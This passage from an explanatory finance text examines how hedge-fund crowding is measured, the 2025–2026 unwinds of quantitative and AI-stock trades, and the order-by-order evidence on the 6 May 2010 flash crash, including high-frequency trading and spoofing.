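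Overlap is more useful for identifying which stocks an unwind would hit. According to CNA's *Tech selloff wipes out hedge fund gains, prompting risk cuts and layoffs* (2026), the research firm PivotalPath found high and rising overlap among the ten largest multi-strategy funds, which divide their capital among many trading teams. It warned that an unwind by these funds could hit many of the same securities.

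### Leverage and flows at prime brokers

Prime brokers are banks that lend money and shares to hedge funds and process their trades. They see their clients' long and short positions every day, and parts of the summaries they send to clients reach the press. In these summaries, gross leverage is the ratio defined earlier, all positions divided by capital. Net leverage subtracts the short positions instead of adding them:

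net leverage = (long positions − short positions) / capital

A fund with $130 of long positions and $80 of short positions per $100 of capital has gross leverage of 210% and net leverage of 50%. If it closes some of both, gross leverage falls and net leverage may hardly change. If it opens new short positions because it expects prices to fall, gross leverage rises. A bank can therefore tell whether a fund is closing positions or betting that prices will fall. NDTV Profit's *Hedge Funds Are Reversing Their AI Bets* reported that in October 2026 Goldman Sachs's clients sold their existing AI stocks 3.5 times as fast as they opened new short positions, so most of the selling came from clients closing positions.

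Leverage can also change without any trades. EconoTimes' *Goldman U.S. Long-Short Clients Cut Leverage as Tech Leads Net Selling* (2026) reports that the gross leverage of one group of Goldman's clients fell by 8.7 percentage points to 207.5% in the week to 6 November. If their net leverage was 50% and every stock fell by 4%, then for each $100 of initial capital, their positions would shrink from $216.20 to $207.55 and their capital to $98. Gross leverage would fall to 211.8%, so price changes alone could explain half of the reported drop, unless the bank had already corrected for them.

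Each bank sees only its own clients, and some of its figures come from models. Ta Nea's *Goldman Sachs* (2026), a Greek newspaper article based on a Bloomberg report, gives Goldman's estimate that trend followers sold $57 billion of shares in the month to about 20 November. These funds buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling. Goldman also used models to project that they could sell another $28.6 billion if the market rose, $65.8 billion if it stayed flat and up to $80.6 billion if it fell.

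These projections resemble the loop-gain calculation for portfolio insurance. They imply that a falling market would add only about $15 billion to the sales expected in a flat one. Most of the projected selling was a delayed response to earlier price falls. The estimate's accuracy depends on Goldman's guess about the funds' rules and size.

### Excess correlation

A firm can look for a crowd using public prices alone. If many funds buy and sell the same stocks at the same time, those stocks will move together more than their businesses would explain. Lou and Polk (2022), in *Comomentum*, applied this idea to two groups of stocks, those a momentum investor would buy and those the investor would sell short. They removed the part of each stock's weekly return that common factors explained, then measured how correlated the remaining returns were within each group. When this excess correlation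 was high, the gains on momentum stocks later reversed strongly, which Lou and Polk attribute to crowded trading that had pushed prices too far.

The financial data company MSCI calculates a similar score. It takes the stocks in the top and bottom fifths of a factor, removes the effects of the market and several other factors, and averages the correlations between pairs of stocks over the last 63 trading days.

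A firm using this score, like one using Cont and Wagalath's method, can mistake shared news for shared selling and will miss funds that sell the same amount every day. The score also reacts slowly, because five days into an unwind, those days make up only 8% of the 63-day window.

### Matching order flow to a strategy

Volpati and colleagues looked for the crowd's trades directly by reconstructing the orders a momentum fund would send each day and comparing them with the actual balance of buyer-initiated and seller-initiated trades. They repeated this for funds that adjust their portfolios at different speeds. The correlation was strongest, at slightly more than 1% in magnitude, for funds that adjust over three to four months. To test whether this was due to chance, they shuffled the data 200 times in six-month blocks. The shuffled data rarely produced correlations as large.

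The correlation was negative, however. On days when momentum funds should have been buying a stock, seller-initiated trades were more common. Volpati and colleagues conclude that the funds were placing limit orders, which state a price and wait for someone to accept it. When a seller accepts a fund's offer to buy, the trade counts as seller-initiated. They cite a study in which one large manager executed 80% of its volume with limit orders. Records from institutional investors, which show who was buying regardless of who initiated the trade, had the expected positive correlation. A firm that looks only at which side initiated the trades could therefore mistake a crowd of buyers using limit orders for sellers.

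The measured correlation for momentum increased from 2012 to 2018 in the market-wide data. For value strategies and strategies that favour small companies, the results were too noisy to show a trend.

Volpati and colleagues also estimated the cost of crowding from prices between 1996 and 2019. The correlation between momentum trades and the same day's returns, which reflects price impact, was about 0.2%. The correlation between momentum holdings and returns, which reflects profit before costs, was about 0.1%. If impact grows in proportion to trade size, a fund pays half of the final impact on average, or about 0.1%, which leaves almost no profit. They could not reconcile their figures with the square-root law. They also found that other versions of momentum were less crowded and still profitable. All six researchers were affiliated with Capital Fund Management, which had a commercial interest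 in that finding.

These correlations are tiny. In the usual statistical sense, a correlation of 1.2% explains only 0.014% of the variation in order flow, though the paper describes momentum trading as explaining 1–2% of it. The method also requires a good guess about the strategy. Momentum is easy to guess because it is based on past returns, but that also means anyone who buys stocks after they rise will look like a momentum fund.

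### Co-impact: the effect that remains for tiny orders

A firm can also find signs of crowding in its own trading records. Its very small orders should barely move the price. If prices still tend to rise on days when it buys a little and fall on days when it sells a little, something else is pushing them in the same direction.

In *Co-impact* (2018), Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues tested this with 7.7 million metaorders that institutional investors placed in American stocks between January 2007 and June 2010. They grouped the orders by size and calculated the average price change from market open to close, in the direction of the order. The square-root law worked well for orders between 0.1% and 10% of the day's volume. For orders below about 0.01%, the price change stopped shrinking and levelled off above zero.

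They explain this by extending the law to include other people's orders:

I = Y × σ × √((Q + M)/V)

Here M is the net number of shares that others trade in the same direction. With Y = 1 and daily volatility of 2%, a crowd that buys 1% of the day's volume has the following effect:

| Firm's own purchase, as a share of the day's volume | Price rise if it buys alone | Price rise with the crowd | Part that its own order adds to the crowd's 0.2% |
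|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.006% | 0.200% | 0.0001 points |
| 0.1% | 0.063% | 0.210% | 0.010 points |
| 1% | 0.200% | 0.283% | 0.083 points |
| 10% | 0.632% | 0.663% | 0.463 points |

To estimate the crowd's effect, the firm plots price change against the size of its own order and extends the curve back to an order size of zero. The price change at that point, 0.2% in this example, is what would have happened without the firm's order.

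The formula assumes that the market responds to the total of all orders, however many investors send them. Bucci and colleagues tested this against the alternative that each order has its own square-root impact, and found that the version using the total fitted the data better. But even the best version explained only 0.35% of the variation in daily price changes, so the effect is visible only as an average over many orders.

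Very weak coordination is enough to produce crowding effects. When many institutions traded the same stock on the same day, the correlation between the directions of their orders was about 0.025, which means two orders had the same direction 51.25% of the time instead of 50%. A firm buying alongside 99 other orders of similar size can then expect about 2.5 more purchases than sales among them. If the firm's direction were unrelated to everyone else's, the effects of the other orders would cancel out on average.

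Some of the measured correlation was not crowding, because the database did not link orders that the same investor had split among several brokers. Part of the effect left at zero size could therefore be an investor's own impact. A firm that uses its own complete records avoids this problem, but if its forecasts are good, prices will move in the predicted direction even when it trades almost nothing. Its effect at zero size therefore combines the crowd's impact with the value of the forecast. Later prices help to separate the two, because price impact partly reverses, while a move caused by correctly forecast news should not.

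Neuman and Voß (2023), in *Trading with the Crowd*, show why it is hard to separate the crowd's effect on a price from the effect of outside news. In their mathematical model, many funds are selling the same asset and share a forecast. If it predicts a fall, they all sell faster and push the price down further, so their selling becomes a second signal that points the same way. As the number of funds grows, each fund's influence on the price shrinks towards zero. The crowd's effect then looks like outside news to each fund, and no fund can reveal the crowd by changing its own orders.

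### Crowding, overfitting and investors leaving

A trading model may earn less than it did in its backtest because of overfitting. Researchers who test hundreds of patterns and keep the best will select some that worked only by luck. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) separated this effect from that of other people learning about a pattern. They took 97 predictors of stock returns from academic papers and compared their profits in three periods: during the original sample, between the end of the sample and publication, and after publication.

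Compared with the original studies, average profits were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A strategy that earned 1% a month in the original study would have earned 0.74% and then 0.42%. Profits that came from luck disappear as soon as the original data end, but most investors learn of a pattern only when the paper appears. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as an upper limit on the effect of overfitting, since some investors may have heard of the result early and traded on it. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to trading by people who had read the research. The papers appeared over several decades, so a single regime change is unlikely to have caused the drop.

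A firm can make the same comparison if it knows when its idea spread, for example when a broker began recommending it. If profits were already far below the backtest before that date, crowding is probably not the main problem.

Poor returns can also come from investors leaving a crowded strategy. If too many investors had been entering value strategies, their purchases should have narrowed the price gap between cheap and expensive stocks. Bouchaud notes that this gap, measured relative to book value, had instead widened since 2016. He describes the losses of 2019 and 2020 as "a Value crash in slow motion", in which investors were withdrawing their money. He roughly estimates that $250 billion of withdrawals would cause a 20% loss, so such an exit could account for the losses.

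### Whether crowding predicts crashes

The evidence conflicts on whether high crowding makes a crash more likely. Barroso, Edelen and Karehnke (2022), in *Crowding and Tail Risk in Momentum Returns*, measured crowding from institutions' holdings and generally found that momentum was less likely to crash when more institutions were following it. They attribute this to investors trading more cautiously when they know others are making the same trade. Lou and Polk's result suggests the opposite, but they measured correlated price movements rather than holdings. The two measures can differ because professional investors can own the same stocks for years without trading them together.

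Bouchaud adds that the most crowded trade is owning shares, which has been profitable over the long run despite many crashes. He argues that the higher returns on such trades compensate investors for the risk of a crash. High crowding is therefore a reason for a firm to estimate what an unwind would cost, but it is little help in predicting when one will happen.

### Summer 2025: a slow loss in a rising market

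From June to late July 2025, quantitative stock funds lost money steadily. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025’s Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that they lost 4.2%, while American shares rose by about 8% to record highs. Managers who pick stocks by studying companies did not have similar losses.

MSCI did not know the funds' positions, so it looked at factor returns. Heavily shorted and volatile stocks did well, while profitable companies and stocks with strong momentum did badly. A fund that owned profitable companies and shorted weak ones would have lost on both sides. Many factors moved about two or more times as far as MSCI's risk model had predicted for the period.

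Stocks with several of these traits rose more than the model could explain. Suppose heavily shorted stocks gain 3% and volatile stocks gain 2%. A model that adds factors together predicts a gain of 5% for a stock that is both. If the stock gains 7%, the extra two percentage points are an interaction effect. MSCI found such effects between heavy shorting and each of the other factors it examined. They are consistent with many funds buying back the same short positions, but individual investors buying volatile, unpopular stocks would produce the same pattern.

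MSCI's other evidence is that its correlation score fell for momentum, profitability and two other factors, which it interprets as funds reducing crowded positions. The fall is limited evidence of this, because if funds had been buying and selling the same stocks in bursts, correlations should have risen during the unwind. The score also covers the previous 63 trading days, so it could have fallen only because the turbulent days of the tariff sell-off in early April 2025 dropped out of it in the first half of July.

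As in August 2007, market-neutral funds lost money while the index rose. Some factor returns also reversed in late July, when the funds reportedly recovered part of their losses. But the losses came much more slowly than in 2007, when Khandani and Lo's contrarian portfolio lost 6.85% in three days and recovered most of it on the fourth. In 2025 the funds lost about 0.11% a day for 38 trading days. A fund that needs cash urgently does not usually take eight weeks to sell, so a forced liquidation like the one inferred for 2007 is unlikely. Many funds may have reduced their positions gradually, or low-quality stocks may have had a long rally unrelated to the funds' trading.

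Data on short positions could help decide between these explanations. If funds were buying back shares, the number of shares sold short should have fallen in the stocks that rose most. If outside buyers drove the rally and the funds kept their short positions, the number should have stayed about the same.

### July 2026: losses from betting against a crowd

A year later, systematic funds, which trade by algorithm, lost money again. CNA (2026), citing a Goldman note of 8 July, reports that their gain for the year had fallen from 14.4% on 22 June to 10.8%. They had lost a quarter of the year's profit, or about 3.1% of the value of their investments, in a little over two weeks. Stock pickers lost 2.2% over the same period.

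The systematic funds' losses came from bets against some of the most crowded markets, including American and Asian shares. Betting against a crowd is a different problem from being part of one. If investors using other methods push up a stock that a fund has sold short, the loss comes from outside the fund's model. It is a sign of crowding among similar funds only if others with similar short positions start buying back the stock. The note does not separate these two kinds of loss.

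The stock pickers were more clearly part of a crowd. Goldman said they were leaving AI-related trades "aggressively", and hedge funds' leverage fell to its lowest level in a year.

### October 2026: funds leave the AI trade

Many funds had kept large AI positions after July. Hindustan Times' *The Month That Rocked the AI Trade and Rewired Wall Street* reports that Morgan Stanley's hedge-fund clients had about 40% of their portfolios in AI hardware stocks in the summer. It also cites a Goldman estimate that AI-related positions produced almost 85% of stock pickers' excess returns in the first half of the year.

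The decline began with outside news. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's revenue projection was $20 billion below what some investors had expected, and AI companies' borrowing costs rose. The following week, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash tech exposure at fastest pace in a decade*, hedge funds cut their technology positions at the fastest pace in at least ten years. Goldman's clients sold enough AI stock in five trading days to reverse all their net buying since the start of 2025.

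The best evidence of a crowd selling comes from Thursday 22 October. Meta fell by 7% after announcing a new class of shares to raise money, and the Nasdaq 100 index of large, mostly technology companies fell by 2.9%. Goldman's basket of stocks popular with hedge funds fell by 4.2% in its worst day since 2011. The Business Times' *Hedge funds log widest daily drawdown since Covid in stock rout* adds that the stocks in funds' most concentrated short positions rose in the second half of the day. An unwind should lower the prices of stocks that funds hold and raise the prices of those they have shorted, whereas bad news about technology would normally lower both. Zhen and Sen, who covered the sell-off for a news agency, also report that, according to market participants, losses in crowded AI trades were forcing funds to sell.

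The funds' sales were small compared with the losses in market value. Goldman's clients sold about $20 billion of technology stocks in two weeks. Over a similar period, four memory and storage makers alone lost more than $700 billion in value. Even if all the selling had been in those four companies, each dollar sold would have had to remove $35 of market value to explain the whole loss. News must have caused much of the decline, either directly or by making other investors unwilling to buy.

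### 5 November 2026: who was selling?

Elections on 3 November led to a rally on 4 November and a crash on 5 November. The Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% and the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, according to cash.ch's *Marktchaos* (2026). Commentators disagreed about whether hedge funds were to blame.

Dagens PS's *Hedgefonderna blöder efter börsraset* (2026), from a Swedish business site, reports Goldman's view that hedge funds closing positions had contributed to the recent turmoil. In a narrower remark quoted by CNA, Goldman's John Flood wrote on Thursday that many funds had reduced risk before the elections, bought during Wednesday's rally, and were now selling the shares they had just bought in large cloud-computing companies. The quoted remark includes no estimate of how much this selling moved the market.

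An analysis published by Hindustan Times calls the funds "innocent". It argues that they had few technology stocks left to sell, and cites data from the bank UBS showing that they had sold more on six days in the previous month. But 5 November could still have been their seventh-heaviest day of selling in about a month. The same article reports that AI made up 32% of hedge funds' portfolios on 9 November, down from 47% in June, so they still had a lot left to sell.

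Goldman's estimates of the funds' losses support part of the UBS-based argument:

| | 22 October | 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −2.9% | −6.4% |
| Stock-picking funds with long and short positions | −1.4% | −1.3% |
| Multi-strategy funds | −1.9% | −1.4% |
| Technology-focused funds | −2.7% | More than −4% |
| Multi-strategy loss per 1% fall in the Nasdaq 100 | 0.66% | 0.22% |

The index fell more than twice as far on 5 November as it had two weeks earlier, yet most funds lost no more than they had then. They were either holding less or making money on their short positions, whereas an unwind of shared positions would normally have hurt both their long and short positions. Technology-focused funds were an exception, since they still had enough exposure to lose heavily.

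Other figures seem to contradict the claim that funds had little left to sell. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade* reports that funds reduced their risk in stocks during the first week of November at the fastest pace in more than ten years. That figure covers a week, while the UBS figure covers one day. If funds sold $10 billion of stock on Monday and Tuesday, bought $4 billion on Wednesday and sold $4 billion on Thursday, their net sales for the week would be a very large $10 billion, although Thursday's were moderate. Funds can also reduce risk by selling index futures, which does not show up as sales of individual stocks.

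Much of the dispute therefore concerns different days. Funds' selling probably made the October decline worse, and UBS's data do not contradict this, since the six heavier days of selling fell mostly or entirely in October. The real disagreement is about how much the funds contributed on 5 November. Better data could help to settle it:

| Evidence from 5 November | If hedge funds caused much of the fall | If news or other sellers caused it |
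|---|---|---|
| Sales by type of investor and by minute, including futures | Funds' sales are a large share of volume and come before or during the steepest falls | Funds sell little, or sell mainly after prices have fallen |
| Similar companies that funds own to different degrees | The companies that funds own most fall furthest | They fall by similar amounts |
| Stocks that funds had sold short | Rise, or fall less than similar stocks, as funds buy them back | Fall with similar stocks |
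| Prices over the following days | Partly recover once the funds stop selling | Mostly stay at the new level |

Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Goldman Sachs* (2026), a Greek report on the bank's analysis of that day, suggests there were other sellers. It attributes most of the pressure to sales of products used to bet on the whole economy or market, rather than to sales of individual stocks. It also mentions worries about stricter AI regulation after the elections, political opposition to data centers and the cost of financing them. Trend followers, hedge funds protecting their portfolios and investors reacting to the election could all have been selling such products. A prime broker's list of stock sales cannot show which of them it was, so investigators need the exchanges' records of who sent each order.

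## Tracing feedback order by order: the flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points before regaining much of the loss. CNNMoney put the temporary loss of market value at $1 trillion. The crash began in a futures contract that traded on a single exchange, which recorded the account on each side of every trade. Investigators therefore had better evidence than the prime brokers' summaries for 5 November 2026, which could not identify the sellers.

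Staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash and published a joint report in September 2010. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010) traces the crash to one large sale and to how other traders' computers responded to it.

### Thirty-six minutes of trading

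The contract was the E-mini, an S&P 500 future worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 at the time. Investors were already nervous about European government debt, and buyers had been withdrawing since the morning. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech by an SEC adviser (Berman, 2010), describes the withdrawal in terms of market depth, the number of contracts in buy orders still waiting at the exchange.

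| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Opening | Waiting orders to buy total about 100,000 contracts |
| 14:32 | With fewer than 50,000 left, a mutual fund group starts to sell 75,000 contracts |
| 14:40 | About 15,000 contracts of buy orders remain, and prices start to plunge |
| 14:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 remain, and the exchange halts trading |
| 14:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
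| 14:51 | The fund group completes its sale |
| 15:08 | The E-mini is back near its level before the drop |

The fund group made the sale, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. The sale produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year. The staffs did not name the seller. According to CNNMoney, the press widely identified it as the asset manager Waddell & Reed, which replied that it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading the contract and had not meant to disrupt the market.

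Three groups bought the first contracts. The first was investors who wanted to hold them. The second was arbitrageurs, who bought the futures and sold either the matching shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Their trades spread the selling to the stock market, as index arbitrage had done in 1987. The third was high-frequency traders and other intermediaries, who buy to resell soon afterwards. High-frequency traders use computers to trade many times a second and rarely hold a large position.

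As other buyers failed to keep up with the selling, the high-frequency traders increasingly sold to one another. The CFTC and SEC report that between 14:45:13 and 14:45:27 these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell by 1.7% in those fifteen seconds, to 1,056 index points.

### The five-second halt

A safeguard at the exchange called Stop Logic then automatically paused trading for five seconds. It does this when a chain of waiting orders is about to push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points. During the pause, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. The market reopened with an auction like the one at the start of each day.

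The price began to recover shortly afterwards, although the fund group was still selling. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts in the thirteen minutes before the halt, and it sold the other 40,000 in the six minutes after it, about two and a half times as fast as before. A fixed price impact per contract cannot explain why the price rose during this faster selling. Once buyers had returned, the market could absorb many more contracts without the price falling.

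The pause probably helped by giving buyers time to place orders and by interrupting the rapid reselling. But there was only one pause, and nobody can observe what the price would have done without it.

### A second crisis in individual stocks

While the futures were recovering, hundreds of stocks and exchange-traded funds kept falling. Between 14:40 and 15:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those at 14:40. Some trades took place at a penny or less, against "stub quotes", the placeholder prices that market makers post when they don't want to trade.

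Many of the sales came from small investors' stop-loss orders, which trigger a sale once a price falls to a chosen level. Like portfolio insurance, these orders turn a fall into further selling. There were few buyers because many of the firms that normally bought had stopped trading.

The investigators interviewed these firms for several months. According to Berman, the firms had reached their own limits on losses, positions or risk, and many suspected that the prices on their screens were errors. They could not trade safely on wrong data, and did not necessarily want to trade even if the data were right. Shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23% one minute and 36% the next. Berman calculated that about $25 million of buying when the shares were down 23% could have stopped the further fall. The shares rose by more than 25% over the following five minutes.

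A fall in price can therefore drive away buyers who have no opinion about the company. Investors in Gennotte and Leland's model of the 1987 crash take a lower price as a sign of bad news, whereas many firms in 2010 took it as a sign that they could not trust their information at all.

### Why volume misled the algorithm

A seller who wants to limit price impact has good reason to trade faster when volume is high. Under the square-root law, an order of a given size moves the price less when volume is higher, because a busy market usually has more willing buyers. But volume can also be high because intermediaries are trading the same contracts many times before they reach someone who wants to keep them.

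The algorithm's own sales therefore contributed to the high volume. Intermediaries bought its contracts and resold them, the reselling increased volume, and the algorithm sold more in the next minute.

A simplified calculation shows how far such a loop could go. Let V be the volume in one minute, so that the algorithm sells 0.09V in the next. Suppose that each contract it sells leads to k further trades, and that B is the volume from everything else. Then

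V(next) = B + 0.09V + k × 0.09V = B + 0.09(1 + k)V

The quantity 0.09(1 + k) is equivalent to the loop gain in the 1987 calculation, but for volume instead of price. If it is below 1, volume settles at B/[1 − 0.09(1 + k)], which is about 2.2B when k = 5. If k exceeds about 10.1, the quantity exceeds 1 and volume grows without limit for as long as the algorithm keeps selling.

The table uses an invented B of 10,000 contracts a minute, with volume starting at that level.

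| Further trades per contract sold (k) | 0.09(1 + k) | Volume after 5 minutes | Volume in the long run | Time to sell 75,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 10,989 | 10,989 | 76 minutes |
| 5 | 0.54 | 21,200 | 21,739 | 40 minutes |
| 9 | 0.90 | 46,856 | 100,000 | 16 minutes |
| 12 | 1.17 | 92,068 | No limit | 10 minutes |

A trader who ignored the feedback loop would expect the algorithm to sell 900 contracts a minute and finish in 83 minutes. With k = 9, the algorithm follows the same instruction but finishes in less than a fifth of that time, so ordinary investors have far less time to respond.

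Programming the algorithm to ignore its own trades would help only a little. With k = 5, the rest of the market's volume would still settle at 1.8B, because it includes the reselling. The seller's own trades cause this reselling, but it looks the same as any other trading in the volume figures.

A rough estimate for the real crash has the same problem. If 35,000 contracts were 9% of the volume before the halt, the market was trading about 29,000 contracts a minute, compared with an average of about 5,900 over the previous three days. The formula gives k = 7.8 if B was still 5,900, but only 5.6 if worried investors had already doubled B. Total volume cannot show which is right. Statistical models of self-exciting order arrival, in which each trade makes further trades more likely, try to separate B from the feedback using the exact times of trades.

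A limit on time or price would have restrained the algorithm whatever the value of k. The CFTC and SEC report that the same fund group had made a similar sale within the previous year, using manual trades and several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. In that earlier sale, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, or fewer than 250 a minute, compared with an average of about 3,900 a minute on 6 May.

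### Following the contracts from account to account

*The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, is the most detailed study of the E-mini that day. They used records of every trade between 3 and 6 May, with codes for the buyer's and seller's accounts. The traders had no official labels, so the researchers sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded.

An account counted as an intermediary if it traded at least 10 contracts on one of the first three days, usually ended the day with a net position of no more than 5% of its volume, and stayed close to that position during the day. Intermediaries kept that label on 6 May regardless of how they traded that day. Otherwise, a firm that abandoned its usual behavior in the crash would have wrongly dropped out of the group.

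| Class | Definition | Role on 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | The 16 most active intermediaries | Never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them |
| Market makers | The other intermediaries, about 190 a day | Never held more than 1,500 |
| Fundamental buyers and sellers | Ended the day having bought or sold a net amount of at least 15% of their own volume | Sellers sold about 34,000 more than buyers bought during the fall |
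| Opportunistic traders | Other accounts that traded at least 10 contracts | Bought most of that excess |
| Small traders | Fewer than 10 contracts a day | Under 1% of volume |

The two groups of intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, while one investor was selling 75,000. They held no more than on earlier days, which fits the theory that intermediaries are willing to bear a fixed amount of risk and demand much lower prices before taking on more. Opportunistic traders could buy more, probably because many were arbitrageurs who reduced their risk by selling shares at the same time.

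High-frequency traders kept trading in the E-mini market. Their share of volume fell from 34% to 29%, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded at least 1.37 million contracts that day, more than 340 times their largest combined holding. Someone watching volume would have seen a very active market, even though these traders could hold only a small fraction of what the fund group was selling.

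### Did high-frequency traders make the crash worse?

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether intermediaries changed their behavior by relating each group's purchases and sales, second by second, to price changes in the same second and the previous twenty. Market makers normally bought when prices fell and sold when they rose, while high-frequency traders did the reverse for the first few seconds after a price change.

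This relationship did not change significantly for high-frequency traders during the fall, but it did for market makers, mainly in how soon they traded after a price change. The fall lasted only 808 seconds, so the test might have missed a moderate change for high-frequency traders.

The same behavior can do more damage when conditions change. Kirilenko and colleagues studied aggressive orders, which trade immediately against orders already waiting. On 3 to 5 May, high-frequency traders made 58% of the aggressive purchases in the last 100 contracts traded at the best available selling price before that price rose, compared with 34% normally. After the price had risen, their share fell to 15%. They followed a similar pattern when prices fell, and on the day of the crash.

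High-frequency traders often took the last contracts available at the old price, just before slower traders needed them. Theorists call this stale-quote sniping. It costs slower traders a small amount per contract in a deep market, but when few buyers are left, removing the last orders at one price moves trading to the next price sooner. Shortly before the halt, the high-frequency traders also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell significantly further as they sold. Market makers kept the contracts they had bought until after the halt.

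The researchers' conclusion became more cautious over time. In a May 2011 draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash, but that their responses to the heavy selling made volatility worse. In a May 2014 draft, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues stated that high-frequency traders had contributed to the crash by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of others. The published version emphasizes that these traders' trading pattern stayed the same during the crash. It draws no causal conclusion from the second-by-second results, because traders' holdings and prices influence each other.

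Their trading records are good evidence for the first part of the 2011 conclusion. These traders did not supply the 34,000 excess contracts, and no new firm of this kind entered the market that day. The second part is plausible but harder to measure. Someone had to take the last order at each price, and if the 16 accounts had been slower, other traders might have taken it moments later.

This study and the regulators' report are also not independent of each other. The CFTC and SEC based part of their account on an early version of the paper, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

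The regulators' figures for the stock market show more of a withdrawal. Berman reports that 17 high-frequency firms accounted for 40 to 50% of the value of shares traded that day, which was normal for them, and that about half of their orders were aggressive. They became net aggressive sellers in the fifteen minutes before 14:45, roughly in line with the rest of the market, and their activity then dropped considerably. He rejects both the claim that these firms directly caused the crash and the claim that they stabilized prices.

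### Was one order large enough?

CME Group, which owns the exchange, objected that the fund group's order was ordinary. The order made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 9% of the volume while the algorithm was running.

The figures are correct, but reselling inflates the volume that CME used for comparison. By other measures the order was very large. When the sale began, the order exceeded all the waiting buy orders in the E-mini market combined. The 35,000 contracts sold before the halt also roughly equaled the entire gap between fundamental selling and buying during the fall. These comparisons show that the order was large enough to matter, but they don't prove that it caused the crash, because traders replace waiting orders as they are filled and other investors were selling too.

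Nanex, a company that sells market data, objected for a different reason. It argued that the fund group had only offered contracts at stated prices and waited for buyers, and had never sent orders that would trade immediately. If so, the group would not have removed buyers' orders from the market. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash*, examined the group's trades and found that half of its orders were limit orders and half were market orders, which accept the best price available. The market orders clearly used up buyers' orders. Limit orders can also push prices down, because other traders see them and lower their own bids.

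### Markets that lost contact with each other

Menkveld and Yueshen place more weight on fragmentation, the division of trading in closely related securities among many venues. The E-mini and SPY follow the same index, so arbitrageurs normally keep their prices together. They suggest that this link may have broken down during the crash and the recovery. Sellers of futures would then have lost access to buyers in the stock market.

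This explanation competes only partly with the regulators' account, because it also starts with a large sale. In this version, the sale does more damage because potential buyers are in a different market. Fragmentation also fits what happened to exchange-traded funds. Kirilenko and colleagues cite Madhavan's finding that the funds that traded at stub quotes had unusually fragmented trading. But that evidence concerns the second crisis and cannot explain why futures fell first, on a single exchange.

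### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader, with 22 criminal counts, including fraud and market manipulation. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the charges included spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can trade against them. On the day of the crash, he had placed sell orders for E-minis worth about $200 million and changed or replaced them 19,000 times. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud.

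False sell orders can lower prices without a single trade. Other traders see many contracts for sale, expect the price to fall, and reduce their bids. Sarao's orders may therefore have contributed to the loss of buyers before 14:40. Kirilenko and colleagues would have missed these orders because they had no data on orders that did not execute.

He is unlikely to have been the main cause. According to the prosecutors' own timeline, he cancelled the orders at around 14:40, before the steepest part of the fall. They also accused him of using the same technique on many other days, when no comparable crash followed. His orders were worth about a twentieth of the fund group's sale, in which other traders actually bought the contracts. Economists who later analyzed the whole order book at millisecond resolution considered it highly unlikely that his orders could have caused the crash, even if they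 were illegal. He may still have contributed slightly to the fall in a market that was already losing buyers.

### Could traders have seen it coming?

A further dispute concerns order-flow toxicity, the danger to those who quote prices that the people trading with them know more than they do. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara proposed a way to measure it called VPIN. It divides trading into blocks of equal volume and estimates how one-sided each block was:

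VPIN = average of |purchases − sales| / block volume, over recent blocks

Each block's score is the size of its trade imbalance, regardless of direction. Trade imbalance is the measure that Volpati and colleagues used. Easley and colleagues found abnormally high scores in the hours before the crash. If the score works, intermediaries could use it to reduce their risk early, and regulators could use it as a warning.

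Andersen and Bondarenko disputed this. They found that VPIN peaked after the crash, and that its apparent ability to predict volatility came mainly from a mechanical link with trading volume. VPIN is also calculated by using price changes to estimate whether the buyer or the seller initiated each trade, so a sharp price fall makes the trading look one-sided. With data that identified the initiating side much more accurately, VPIN behaved very differently.

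On this evidence, a firm should use VPIN as a warning only if it predicts better than volume and volatility alone. Even with a reliable warning, intermediaries would drain liquidity if they all reduced their risk at the same reading.

Market depth would have been a more direct signal, but traders could see only part of it. The exchange's public data covered ten price steps in each direction, or about 0.2% of the price, while the E-mini fell by more than 5%. The loss of buyers was mostly below that range. The gap between the best buying and selling prices stayed narrow, and orders within about 0.1% of the current price remained stable for most of the afternoon.

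### What complete records settled

Twelve days after the crash, the regulators knew that one firm had sold 75,000 contracts between 14:32 and 14:51. Berman explains that they did not yet blame the firm because about half of its sales came while prices were recovering, so price and volume alone did not suggest a leading role. The order book changed that assessment by showing how buyers had disappeared, and the account records showed how other traders had responded to the sale.

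The records also showed that buyers disappeared from the futures market before they disappeared from individual stocks, which ruled out the stock market as the origin of the fall. The interviews made several other possible causes less likely, including delays in public price data and a New York Stock Exchange rule that briefly slowed trading in volatile shares. Firms had noticed both, but most said that neither had prevented them from trading.

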